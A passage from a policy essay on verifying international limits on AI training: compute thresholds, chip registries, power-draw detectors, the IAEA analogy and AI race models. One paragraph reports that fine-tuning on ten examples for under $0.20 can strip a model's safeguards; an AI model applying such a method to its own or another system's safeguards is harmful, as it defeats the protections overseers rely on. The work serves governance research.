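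She suggests that rivals develop monitoring tools together, so that each knows what the tools can and cannot do. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, a treaty limiting the size of underground tests took effect. The two governments had signed it in 1974 but had not ratified it, partly because of disputes over verification.

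## What could inspectors verify about advanced AI?

Developers create an advanced AI system in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well on its training data. The finished weights are a computer file that the owner can copy. Running the copies to answer questions or write software is called inference. Inference uses much the same chips as training, so an inspector could not tell just by looking at the equipment which one it was being used for.

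Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where peaceful and military work look alike, in how easy it is to verify. A data centre with thousands of chips is large and needs a lot of power and cooling, so it is easier to find than a secret fermenter. But the same chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and a military programme, so an inspector could learn something about all three uses.

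### What states might promise

Daley's example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, measured in operations (FLOP), and let monitors follow each run. Each country would get warning of the other's progress without having to stop its own training. A stricter agreement could ban runs above that amount, set rules for the runs it allows, or restrict how states use the finished models.

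| Commitment | What inspectors must establish | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a compute limit | How much work all of a state's chips did, including undeclared ones | Chip counts, usage records, power measurements, searches for hidden sites |
| Declared runs follow agreed rules, such as a ban on certain training data | What the model, data and code contain | The files themselves, or tests that run on them in private |
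| Nobody uses a model beyond agreed limits | Where every copy of the weights is and what it is doing | Control over the weights, logs of requests and answers |

Inspectors could check a compute limit without reading a company's code, but they would have to account for a whole country's chips. To check rules about the content of a run, they may need to visit only one data centre, but they would have to test its most valuable secrets. The tests are also weak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) reports that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

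Limits on use are the hardest to check, because a small model can run on a laptop. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest keeping the weights of a dangerous model inside a few closely watched data centres from the start. Once a copy leaves those centres, inspectors may never be able to monitor all its uses. Protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years.

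Governments could go further and restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such limits. The mechanisms are aimed at covert projects as well as declared laboratories and chips.

### Is the declaration correct and complete?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, start from a framework that the IAEA uses for nuclear material. They consider only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for months. A state declares its chips and what it did with them, and inspectors test whether the declaration is correct and complete. This involves four questions:

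1. Did the declared work happen as the state described it?
2. Did that work follow the agreed rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
4. Does the state have large numbers of chips that it has not declared?

A cheating state will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a false record, an 80 per cent chance of detecting secret work in a declared data centre, and a 20 per cent chance of detecting a hidden data centre. The state would build the hidden data centre, so the whole system would have about a 20 per cent chance of catching it. Better checks on the records would not change this. Baker and colleagues add that a state might also combine several small violations, which this rule of thumb ignores.

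### How long does a large run take?

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 operations and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The number of chip-days needed to reach the limit is

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million.

For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the assumed speed is about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. The calculation assumes that the chips never stop and that each works as efficiently in a large group as in a small one. Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have more than twice the H100's top speed, so 10^15 useful operations a second is a reasonable round figure for 2026. At that speed, the run takes 1.2 million chip-days.

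| Chips | Days at 4 × 10^14 operations a second | Days at 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 1,160 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 116 |
| 100,000 | 29 | 12 |

Even 100,000 chips is no longer an extreme number, since Baker and colleagues wrote that leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands in early 2025. With 300,000 of the faster chips, the run would take less than four days. A lower limit would leave even less time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 operations as a common proposal for a first limit, which 100,000 of the faster chips would reach in 28 hours.

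If inspectors visit a data centre once every 30 days, on dates the operator cannot predict, a visit has a 96 per cent chance of falling within a 29-day training run, a 39 per cent chance for a 12-day run and 13 per cent for a four-day run. To be sure of arriving in the first half of a 12-day run, inspectors would have to visit every six days.

Records could reveal the run afterwards, but by then the state might already have copied the model. Daley points out that such a finding would come too late to serve as a warning. For the largest data centres, inspectors would therefore need instruments that monitor continuously, and would visit mainly to check that nobody had tampered with them. Even then, governments would have little time to respond. If an instrument raised the alarm on the first day of a 12-day run and governments took a week to assess it, they would have about four days left to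 act.

Inspectors would have much longer to find a small hidden site. With 1,000 of the faster chips, a state would need more than three years to reach the limit, unless better training methods reduced the number of operations it needed. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited run take over 100 times as long. In the table, this is roughly the difference between cheating with 100,000 chips and with 1,000.

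### One declared run, step by step

Suppose a company declares a run of 5 × 10^25 operations, half the limit, on 20,000 of the older chips. The run needs 1.45 million chip-days, so it should take 72 days.

The inspectors first need to know which chips the company has. For new chips, the inventory can begin at the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Each chip would get an entry in a registry, and its owner would report every sale or move. Older chips are a bigger problem because millions existed by 2024 and, as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody was tracking them centrally. At the data centre, inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the registry, which works only if the chips' identities are hard to forge. If 1,000 of the 20,000 were missing, the IAEA's sampling formula implies that 46 checks would give a 90 per cent chance of noticing. Cameras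 and controls at the exits could then preserve continuity of knowledge between visits.

The company also declares the data centre's layout, its power supply and the connections between the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors, like those of the IAEA, check the building's design during construction, to make sure that it has no hidden space for more chips. The connections matter because chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data.

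Inspectors could next check usage records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), companies that rent out computing already collect, for commercial reasons, much of what inspectors would want, including chip types, the hours each customer uses, power drawn and network traffic. These records show how much work took place but little about its content. For the declared run, the company would also have to keep its code, training data and intermediate results, such as copies of the weights saved during training.

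Inspectors can test these records by repeating parts of the run. They pick short stretches at random, start from the saved weights, and check whether trusted chips produce the same result. If the company has divided the run into 100,000 stretches and falsified 5 per cent of them, repeating 45 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch. Those 45 repeats would take about 650 chip-days, or about a week on 100 chips. Large AI computations do not always give the same result twice, so inspectors must accept an approximate match. A dishonest operator might also design records to pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list better defences against this as an unsolved problem.

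Repeating part of the declared run does not show what else the chips did. Over 90 days, a data centre with 20,000 chips provides 1.8 million chip-days. Suppose the run used 1.45 million, customers used 250,000, and repairs and idle time took 60,000. That leaves 40,000 chip-days unexplained, or 1.4 per cent of what a prohibited run would need. This balance resembles the IAEA's calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF), and in both, the same percentage error matters more when the total is larger. A 5 per cent error in the inspectors' estimate of the total work at this data centre would be 90,000 chip-days, too little to matter much. In a country with two million such chips, it would be nine million chip-days, enough for three prohibited runs. As with plutonium, the errors at different sites would partly cancel only if they were independent.

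Finally, inspectors have to look for undeclared chips. Satellites can spot large construction sites, and infrared images can show heat, but many industrial buildings look similar. Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips if it could get the chips. Searching for buildings may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter. That is a risky assumption, because developers can train one model across several sites, as Google did with an early version of Gemini. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves open whether ordinary consumer chips, which a registry of specialised chips would miss, could also be used to violate an agreement.

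A suspicion about an undeclared site should lead to an inspection. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes that unusual computing patterns should trigger one automatically. Otherwise another government has to make an accusation, and governments have avoided doing so when the suspect had a powerful ally. No government has used the challenge inspections available for chemical weapons, which is a reason to take the proposal seriously, although automatic triggers would also make false alarms more disruptive.

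### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could answer all four questions on its own.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign a record of the code and data they run | Limited versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The devices and the analysis need development, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
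| Physical sensors | Meters measure power or other signals, while trusted chips repeat samples of the work | Early tests exist, but the analysis is incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon, with unclear effectiveness |
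| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and cyber operations | Already in use, but other states find the results hard to check |

A chip's record of its own work could be the most precise evidence. But the inspected state may control the chip and perhaps the factory that made it, and researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing more secure chips and making enough of them to matter would take two to five years. Adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof case to existing equipment might take one to three years.

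Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, since their makers can put security before speed and both sides can examine the design. But inspectors using them have to infer from outside what the chips are doing, so Baker and colleagues consider the devices best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work. The strictest checks might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

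The human layers need much less preparation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. If 287 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. If only 30 carefully chosen people knew about the violation, the chance would be 26 per cent. The number who need to know may also fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

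The six layers are not fully independent, so several could fail together. A small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and informants at once. All three technical layers need hardware that both sides trust, which does not yet exist in the required form. The layers still support each other, because a state that tampers with its chips or builds a hidden site has to involve more people, any of whom might talk.

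### Can physical access replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the technical methods need years of development, but they are hopeful because inspectors with enough access could do some of the same jobs with simple tools. For example, a chip might prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to take at least two years to develop. Inspectors could instead begin counting chips within a year and use cameras to check whether anyone moved them.

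With physical access, inspectors could even restrict what the chips do by dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. The slow connections could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not enough data for the groups to train a large model together. A single group of the faster chips would need about 25 years to complete 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind without seeing the code. The arrangement would obstruct permitted work with images and video, and new training methods might make it less effective.

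Baker and colleagues are more cautious about such measures. They treat inspections for hidden sites, cameras and satellite images as supplements to the six layers, because each one covers too little or could be evaded by a capable state. The two groups disagree partly because they ask different questions. Scher and Thiergart ask what governments could do soon if they badly wanted an agreement, while Baker and colleagues ask which measures could, on their own, withstand a state determined to cheat.

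Inspectors with access to data centres could probably find out where chips are and how they are connected. They would learn less about what the chips compute, unless they also saw the code. Scher and Thiergart assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of September 2001, but on a global scale. Without it, their solution runs into the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because entering a rival's data centres is the sort of access that states refuse. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) seeks a compromise through equipment that rival states could quickly add to existing data centres.

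### What the tests of 2026 found

Several teams have tested whether electrical measurements can reveal that chips are training a model. During training, the chips alternate between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. This cycle repeats about once a second. When the chips serve customers, their work changes constantly, so their power use has no regular rhythm.

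Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. It needs only a meter outside the operator's control that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, the detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. If inspectors tested every five-minute period separately, an honest operator would face about three false alarms a day.

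The team then tried eight ways of disguising the training. Only one evaded the detector, hiding the run in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. At that rate, daily tests at 100 honest data centres would produce about 37 false alarms a year, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one.

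In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent. If large runs needed the same proportion of extra compute, the 29-day run in the earlier table would take 56 to 106 days, which would give other states more time to respond. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought many methods of this kind would be easy to fool, partly because a government could tolerate some loss of efficiency. The new result suggests that the loss could be much larger than they had in mind, though a rich government might still accept it.

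All these figures come from a model of a data centre, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real one. Their detector also reacts to any other work with a similar rhythm. It would be most useful at a data centre that claims to do no large training. Where some training is legal, inspectors still have to work out how much took place.

Other teams have measured real chips, but from much closer. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a probe around a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues also cite Rahman and Tajdari, who used the chips' own usage counters to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, though this fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest disguised workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply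 Current* (2026) used recordings from an Nvidia H200 in which some training was hidden inside declared customer work. Nobody yet knows how well results from individual chips will apply to a building with 100,000 of them.

A power meter cannot replace the other checks. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) has to assume that the declared computation ran, because power readings alone cannot confirm it. Inspectors would still have to rerun samples of the work. They might also want a record of the data entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the centre's external connection that would process the traffic for later checks, but the design is so far only schematic.

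### Checking the work without learning the secrets

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. One is a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspectors supply the chips and make sure they work correctly. The inspected state can then send in its code and weights for testing. Because it controls what leaves the building, the inspectors receive only a short answer, such as whether the run followed the rules.

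Both sides would have to believe that nobody had planted a weakness in the equipment. Scher and Thiergart think building that trust might take years of joint work, because so many companies help make each chip. Some modern chips offer a smaller version of the same idea, called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows the other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic and OpenMined in a pilot project to test AI safety. MIRI warns that current chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

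Cryptographic proofs can replace some of this trust by showing that a particular model produced a particular answer, but proving every step of a large model's work takes a great deal of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that avoids most of this computation by checking only selected parts of the calculation. In its present form, the proof may reveal some of the model's internal values, so the method needs better privacy before rivals could use it on secret models.

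Daley extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from single instruments to all cooperative monitoring under an agreement. He calls this "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but stresses that the work does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

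Even short answers can reveal secrets if there are enough of them. A long series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and a rival could combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. If the inspected state then gives inspectors less data, its rival becomes less certain and asks for more access. Daley proposes that the two sides test for leaks together before they negotiate. He also wants limits on how long inspectors keep their data, since later AI systems may find more secrets in it.

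## How far does the IAEA model carry over to AI?

Even if inspectors could check data centres without learning their secrets, some organisation would have to employ them, and governments would need a reason to let them in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would do for chips what the NPT does for nuclear material. Its members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.

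*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA is one of the models they discuss most, and most of these discussions stress how different AI is from nuclear technology.

| Point of comparison | Nuclear material | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Threshold | The amount needed for one bomb | An agreed number of operations |
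| Time from violation to harm | Days to months to make bomb parts | Days to months to train a model, which can then start work at once |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them |
| Owners | Governments and regulated companies | Mostly private companies |
| Reward for accepting inspection | Nuclear trade and technology | Access to chips |

### The input and the threshold

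The analogy is strongest for chips. Belfield reports that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield and colleagues estimated that fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip, so a registry could ignore ordinary computers. It could begin with reports from only six companies.

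Critics reply that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Chips are also easy to smuggle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, roughly the number that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could hide from satellites.

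Accounting also works less well for chips than for plutonium, because a state can misuse chips without removing any from its stock. Diverting 8 kg of plutonium leaves the stock 8 kg short, but a state that uses 10,000 chips for a prohibited training run still has all 10,000 afterwards. An inventory would show whether chips were missing, but to detect misuse, inspectors would have to measure use continuously, which the IAEA does not need to do for a sealed can of plutonium.

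The computing threshold for AI has a weaker basis than the IAEA's threshold for nuclear material. The IAEA's "significant quantity" depends on how much material a bomb needs, which is fixed by physics even though experts dispute the figure. A limit of 10^26 operations is a proxy for what a model might be able to do. Belfield defends it as practical because governments can measure planned computing before training, whereas they often learn a system's abilities only afterwards, when it may be too late to prevent harm. The limit also exempts smaller developers.

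### Time and copying

Belfield expects monitoring to be manageable because the largest training runs take months and only a few companies can carry them out, once or twice a year. Critics cited in Hatz's review object that AI develops faster than international institutions can respond. Both can be right, because a run may last long enough to be detected but not long enough for governments to agree on a response, a problem the IAEA also has with separated plutonium.

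The two cases differ more once the forbidden work is complete. A state that has made one bomb needs more material for the second, so inspectors who arrive late can still limit the damage, whereas a trained model can be copied for almost nothing. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. A state that steals a model's weights skips training, the most expensive and visible stage, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

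Many developers also publish their models' weights. Gomes reports that the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that people can run reduced versions of some of them on consumer hardware. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a small set of examples, can remove its safeguards. In one experiment he cites, this took only ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing, which is too little for any compute limit to detect.

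Belfield proposes controlling the training run, before there is a model to copy. This could work for a future model whose developer agrees to keep it private, but it cannot recover models already in circulation, and a single breach could undo it. Gomes prefers to build checks into the chips that run the models, overseen by an international body with functions like the IAEA's. He accepts that older chips without these checks would remain a problem.

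### Owners and rewards

Hatz's critics see another obstacle in the fact that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. This difference seems less serious than the others. IAEA and OPCW inspectors already enter privately owned plants, because the state that signs an agreement can require its companies to admit them. Belfield adds that a government could refuse a company large numbers of chips unless the company accepted oversight. AI companies' commercial secrets may be more valuable than a fuel plant's, but that affects how inspectors should work, not whether a state can let them in.

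A proposed International AI Organisation would avoid much of this intrusion. It would certify countries' regulations, as international bodies do in aviation and shipping, and leave national regulators to supervise companies. That might suit allies, but it would do less for the United States and China, since each would have to trust a regulator that answers to its rival.

The plan's biggest problem with the states that matter most is its reward. Belfield would offer chips to states that accept inspection, as the NPT offers nuclear trade. He argues that chips make a good incentive because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. A state that broke the rules and lost its supply would therefore fall behind, even if it had a stockpile.

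Access to AI chips could appeal to many governments. Gomes cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and that only 30 of those countries host the chips used for AI. But the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in large AI clusters, and its own companies design the leading chips, so it does not need another state's permission to buy them. China, with about 15 per cent, has more to gain, but American export controls exist largely to keep these chips from China.

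Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. His plan would let China regain access if it showed that it met the standards, but until then inspectors would be checking the countries Washington worries about least. China might also invest more in its own chips, which would weaken the incentive. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a highly capable model in January 2025 despite the export controls, though outsiders dispute how much such cases show about the controls' effect.

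The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept IAEA safeguards. An AI agency designed the same way could stop other countries from catching up while leaving the leaders, whose systems would be the most dangerous, unmonitored. New START is a closer precedent for an agreement between the United States and China, because the United States and Russia inspected each other and neither accepted inspections in exchange for access to technology.

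Critics also doubt that governments agree enough about the danger to accept such limits. Hiroshima showed in 1945 what a nuclear weapon could do, and AI has had no comparable event. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence of the danger. But the Baruch Plan failed in 1946 even though governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons. One study in Hatz's review argues that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will likewise reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

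Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Analysts can learn from a policy that worked for uranium even if it would fail for software, and they can use the vocabulary of the nuclear debate to discuss stability and deterrence. This is a sensible reason to study the IAEA, but it is far from enough to justify copying it.

### How a compute limit ages

A limit on training compute weakens as developers find methods that achieve the same result with fewer operations. Suppose the number of operations needed for a given capability halves every year. After five years, a training run just under the original limit would produce a system that would have needed 32 times as much compute when the limit was set. To hold capability constant, governments would have to halve the limit every year.

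Better training methods would also make hidden sites more useful. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 of the faster chips needed more than three years to reach 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the requirement to 10^25, the same site could finish in under four months. Inspectors would have to look for smaller buildings and would have less time to find them.

The halving rate is invented, but there is evidence that efficiency changes quickly. Gomes cites Stanford's finding that the price of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30 per cent a year, which would only have halved the price over that period. The rest of the fall must have other causes, such as smaller models, better software or lower profit margins. These are prices for using a model rather than training one, so they do not show how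 fast a training limit would become outdated.

A limit on training also doesn't cover the extra computing a model can do during use. Some recent models, called reasoning models, work through a question at length before answering. Daley points out that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. Two states could hold identical weights, trained within the limit, and the state with more chips could get better results. Inspectors would then have to measure how much computing goes into answering questions, and most of that would be ordinary commercial work.

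Whether the limit should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Belfield wants it to rise so that it covers only the largest systems. By his figures, GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, and another increase of that size was possible by 2030. A rising limit makes sense for watching the leading developers, but the limit has to fall if the purpose is to keep everyone below a dangerous level of capability. An agreement that tried to do both would probably need two limits.

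The IAEA's history suggests that governments might not revise the numbers fast enough. The agency took about 13 years from its founding to agree on its model safeguards agreement. After the failure in Iraq, it took six years to approve the Additional Protocol, which dozens of states still do not have. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades preparing verification for the nuclear test ban, and thinks AI needs short cycles of testing and revision.

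States could give a technical body the power to change the limit without a new treaty. The IAEA's Board did something similar in 1992 when it required states to provide design information earlier, but Iran later stopped following that rule while the agency insisted it was binding. An AI agreement could avoid that dispute by stating from the start how often the limit will change and what happens if the parties disagree. Changing the limit would still be hard, because every revision would favour some states over others. A state with few chips and efficient methods would resist a lower limit, while a rival with many chips might demand one.

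### Warning without a cap

In Daley's example, the United States and China declare their large training runs. He calls this reciprocal warning, and it is a weaker bargain than a cap on capability because neither side gives up the work. An outdated threshold would also do less harm, since it would make the warnings less informative rather than let a banned capability through.

A jointly run secretariat would receive limited records of chip use, compare them with inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what would follow, such as more inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets. Other countries that host chips would have to cooperate too.

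Daley thinks such a bargain is plausible only if both states expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the cost of an emergency effort to catch up exceeds the benefit of secrecy. He assumes these conditions to study verification, and does not claim that they hold.

A simple calculation shows why the leader might refuse. Suppose that whichever state makes the next major advance first has a probability d of turning it into a lasting monopoly, worth 100 to the winner and costing the other state 100. The slower state also has to spend 10 on an emergency response. Reciprocal warning prevents both the monopoly and the emergency. A state that expects to be first with probability a should accept warning if

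a × 100d < (1 − a) × (100d + 10).

Two evenly matched states should both accept, whatever the value of d. A state with a 60 per cent chance of being first should accept only if d is below 20 per cent, and a state with an 80 per cent chance only if d is below about 3 per cent. To accept, the leader therefore has to believe that its lead is fragile or would not bring much lasting power.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they find falling behind a rival unacceptable. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. A government willing to take that risk to keep up would see reciprocal warning mainly as help for its rival.

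The leading state's view could change if it also feared an accident, because the calculation includes only the gain from being first and not a disaster that harms both states. Even a confident leader might prefer warning if it let both states slow down. But theorists disagree about whether states slow down when they know more about a rival.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.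 When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To win, the weaker team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth no more than s − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − e) × s. The weaker team will therefore stay behind if s is no greater than Δ / e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the leader sets s at 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

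If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can expect to win and takes fewer risks. A reckless winner is then likely only when both teams are weak. If neither team knows even its own capability, neither can tell whether cutting safety will help, so both are more careful. The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know everything |
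|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With strong enmity, learning about the rival never helps in these examples and sometimes makes disaster much more likely. But in the last row, where enmity is lower and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, two teams that know everything are safer than two that know only about themselves.

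These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, even by a tiny margin. Only the winner's safety matters, and the teams choose once, with no chance to respond or make an agreement.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the first assumption by adding luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning is

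1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in scores and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

Knowing each other's capabilities can now make states either more or less careful. They compete less if they discover a large gap, because cutting safety would not change the result much, but they cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. They still assume that a disaster harms both states equally and that each state chooses its safety level once. If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know.

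Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate monitoring would probably have reduced the pressure to build. But information sped up the race in 1957, when the Americans learned from the launch of the satellite Sputnik that a close rival was ahead. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

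*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 laboratory study of simulated races, found that falling behind led participants to make more unsafe choices. This complicates the idea that a distant follower gives up. Unsafe choices brought participants faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but increased their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The risk fell on the individual player, so the experiment does not show what people would do if their recklessness could harm everyone.

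This matters more for reciprocal warning, where each state would learn roughly how far the other had got, than for inspections that check only whether a state has stayed within a limit. People call both "transparency", so the distinction is easy to miss.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies the second kind of information. In its model, two companies advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger of a disaster depends on how far the leader has gone, and it ends once both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at or before a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may be afraid to stop first, and they may race until a disaster happens.

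Faster detection does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When the two companies trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, though still better monitoring restores it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the model may also apply to states. Companies in the model cannot restart, but a government could, so inspectors would have to keep checking after it stopped.

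*Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents a 2026 model that includes another delay inspectors would face. In the model, a company deploys new capabilities some time after developing them internally, and rivals can't observe them until then. Monitoring that waited for a public release would miss that period.

### What companies and governments have accepted

Some company leaders have described their position as much like the one in these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed down.

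On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that this voluntary accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. All six companies are American, and auditing them is not verification between states. A Chinese government that doubted American restraint would still need its own evidence.

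Gan uses a model of three companies to argue that the accord will not slow the race. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and audits do not change that. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing each devotes to research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, without limiting speed, would cut the risk only to 54 per cent.

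The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the other figures depend on them. In the model, each month of safety research makes all later systems safer, so delay is very valuable. If safety research progressed more slowly, a common limit would achieve less. The conclusion about incentives needs fewer assumptions. If an audit leaves companies free to choose their speed, each still has a reason to go faster.

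In the model, slowing down a single company achieves much less than a rule that binds every company, because the company's rivals slow only part of the way. A rule that covered only American companies would also achieve much less if Chinese companies continued to race. Extending the rule to both countries would require verification between states, which the accord leaves out.

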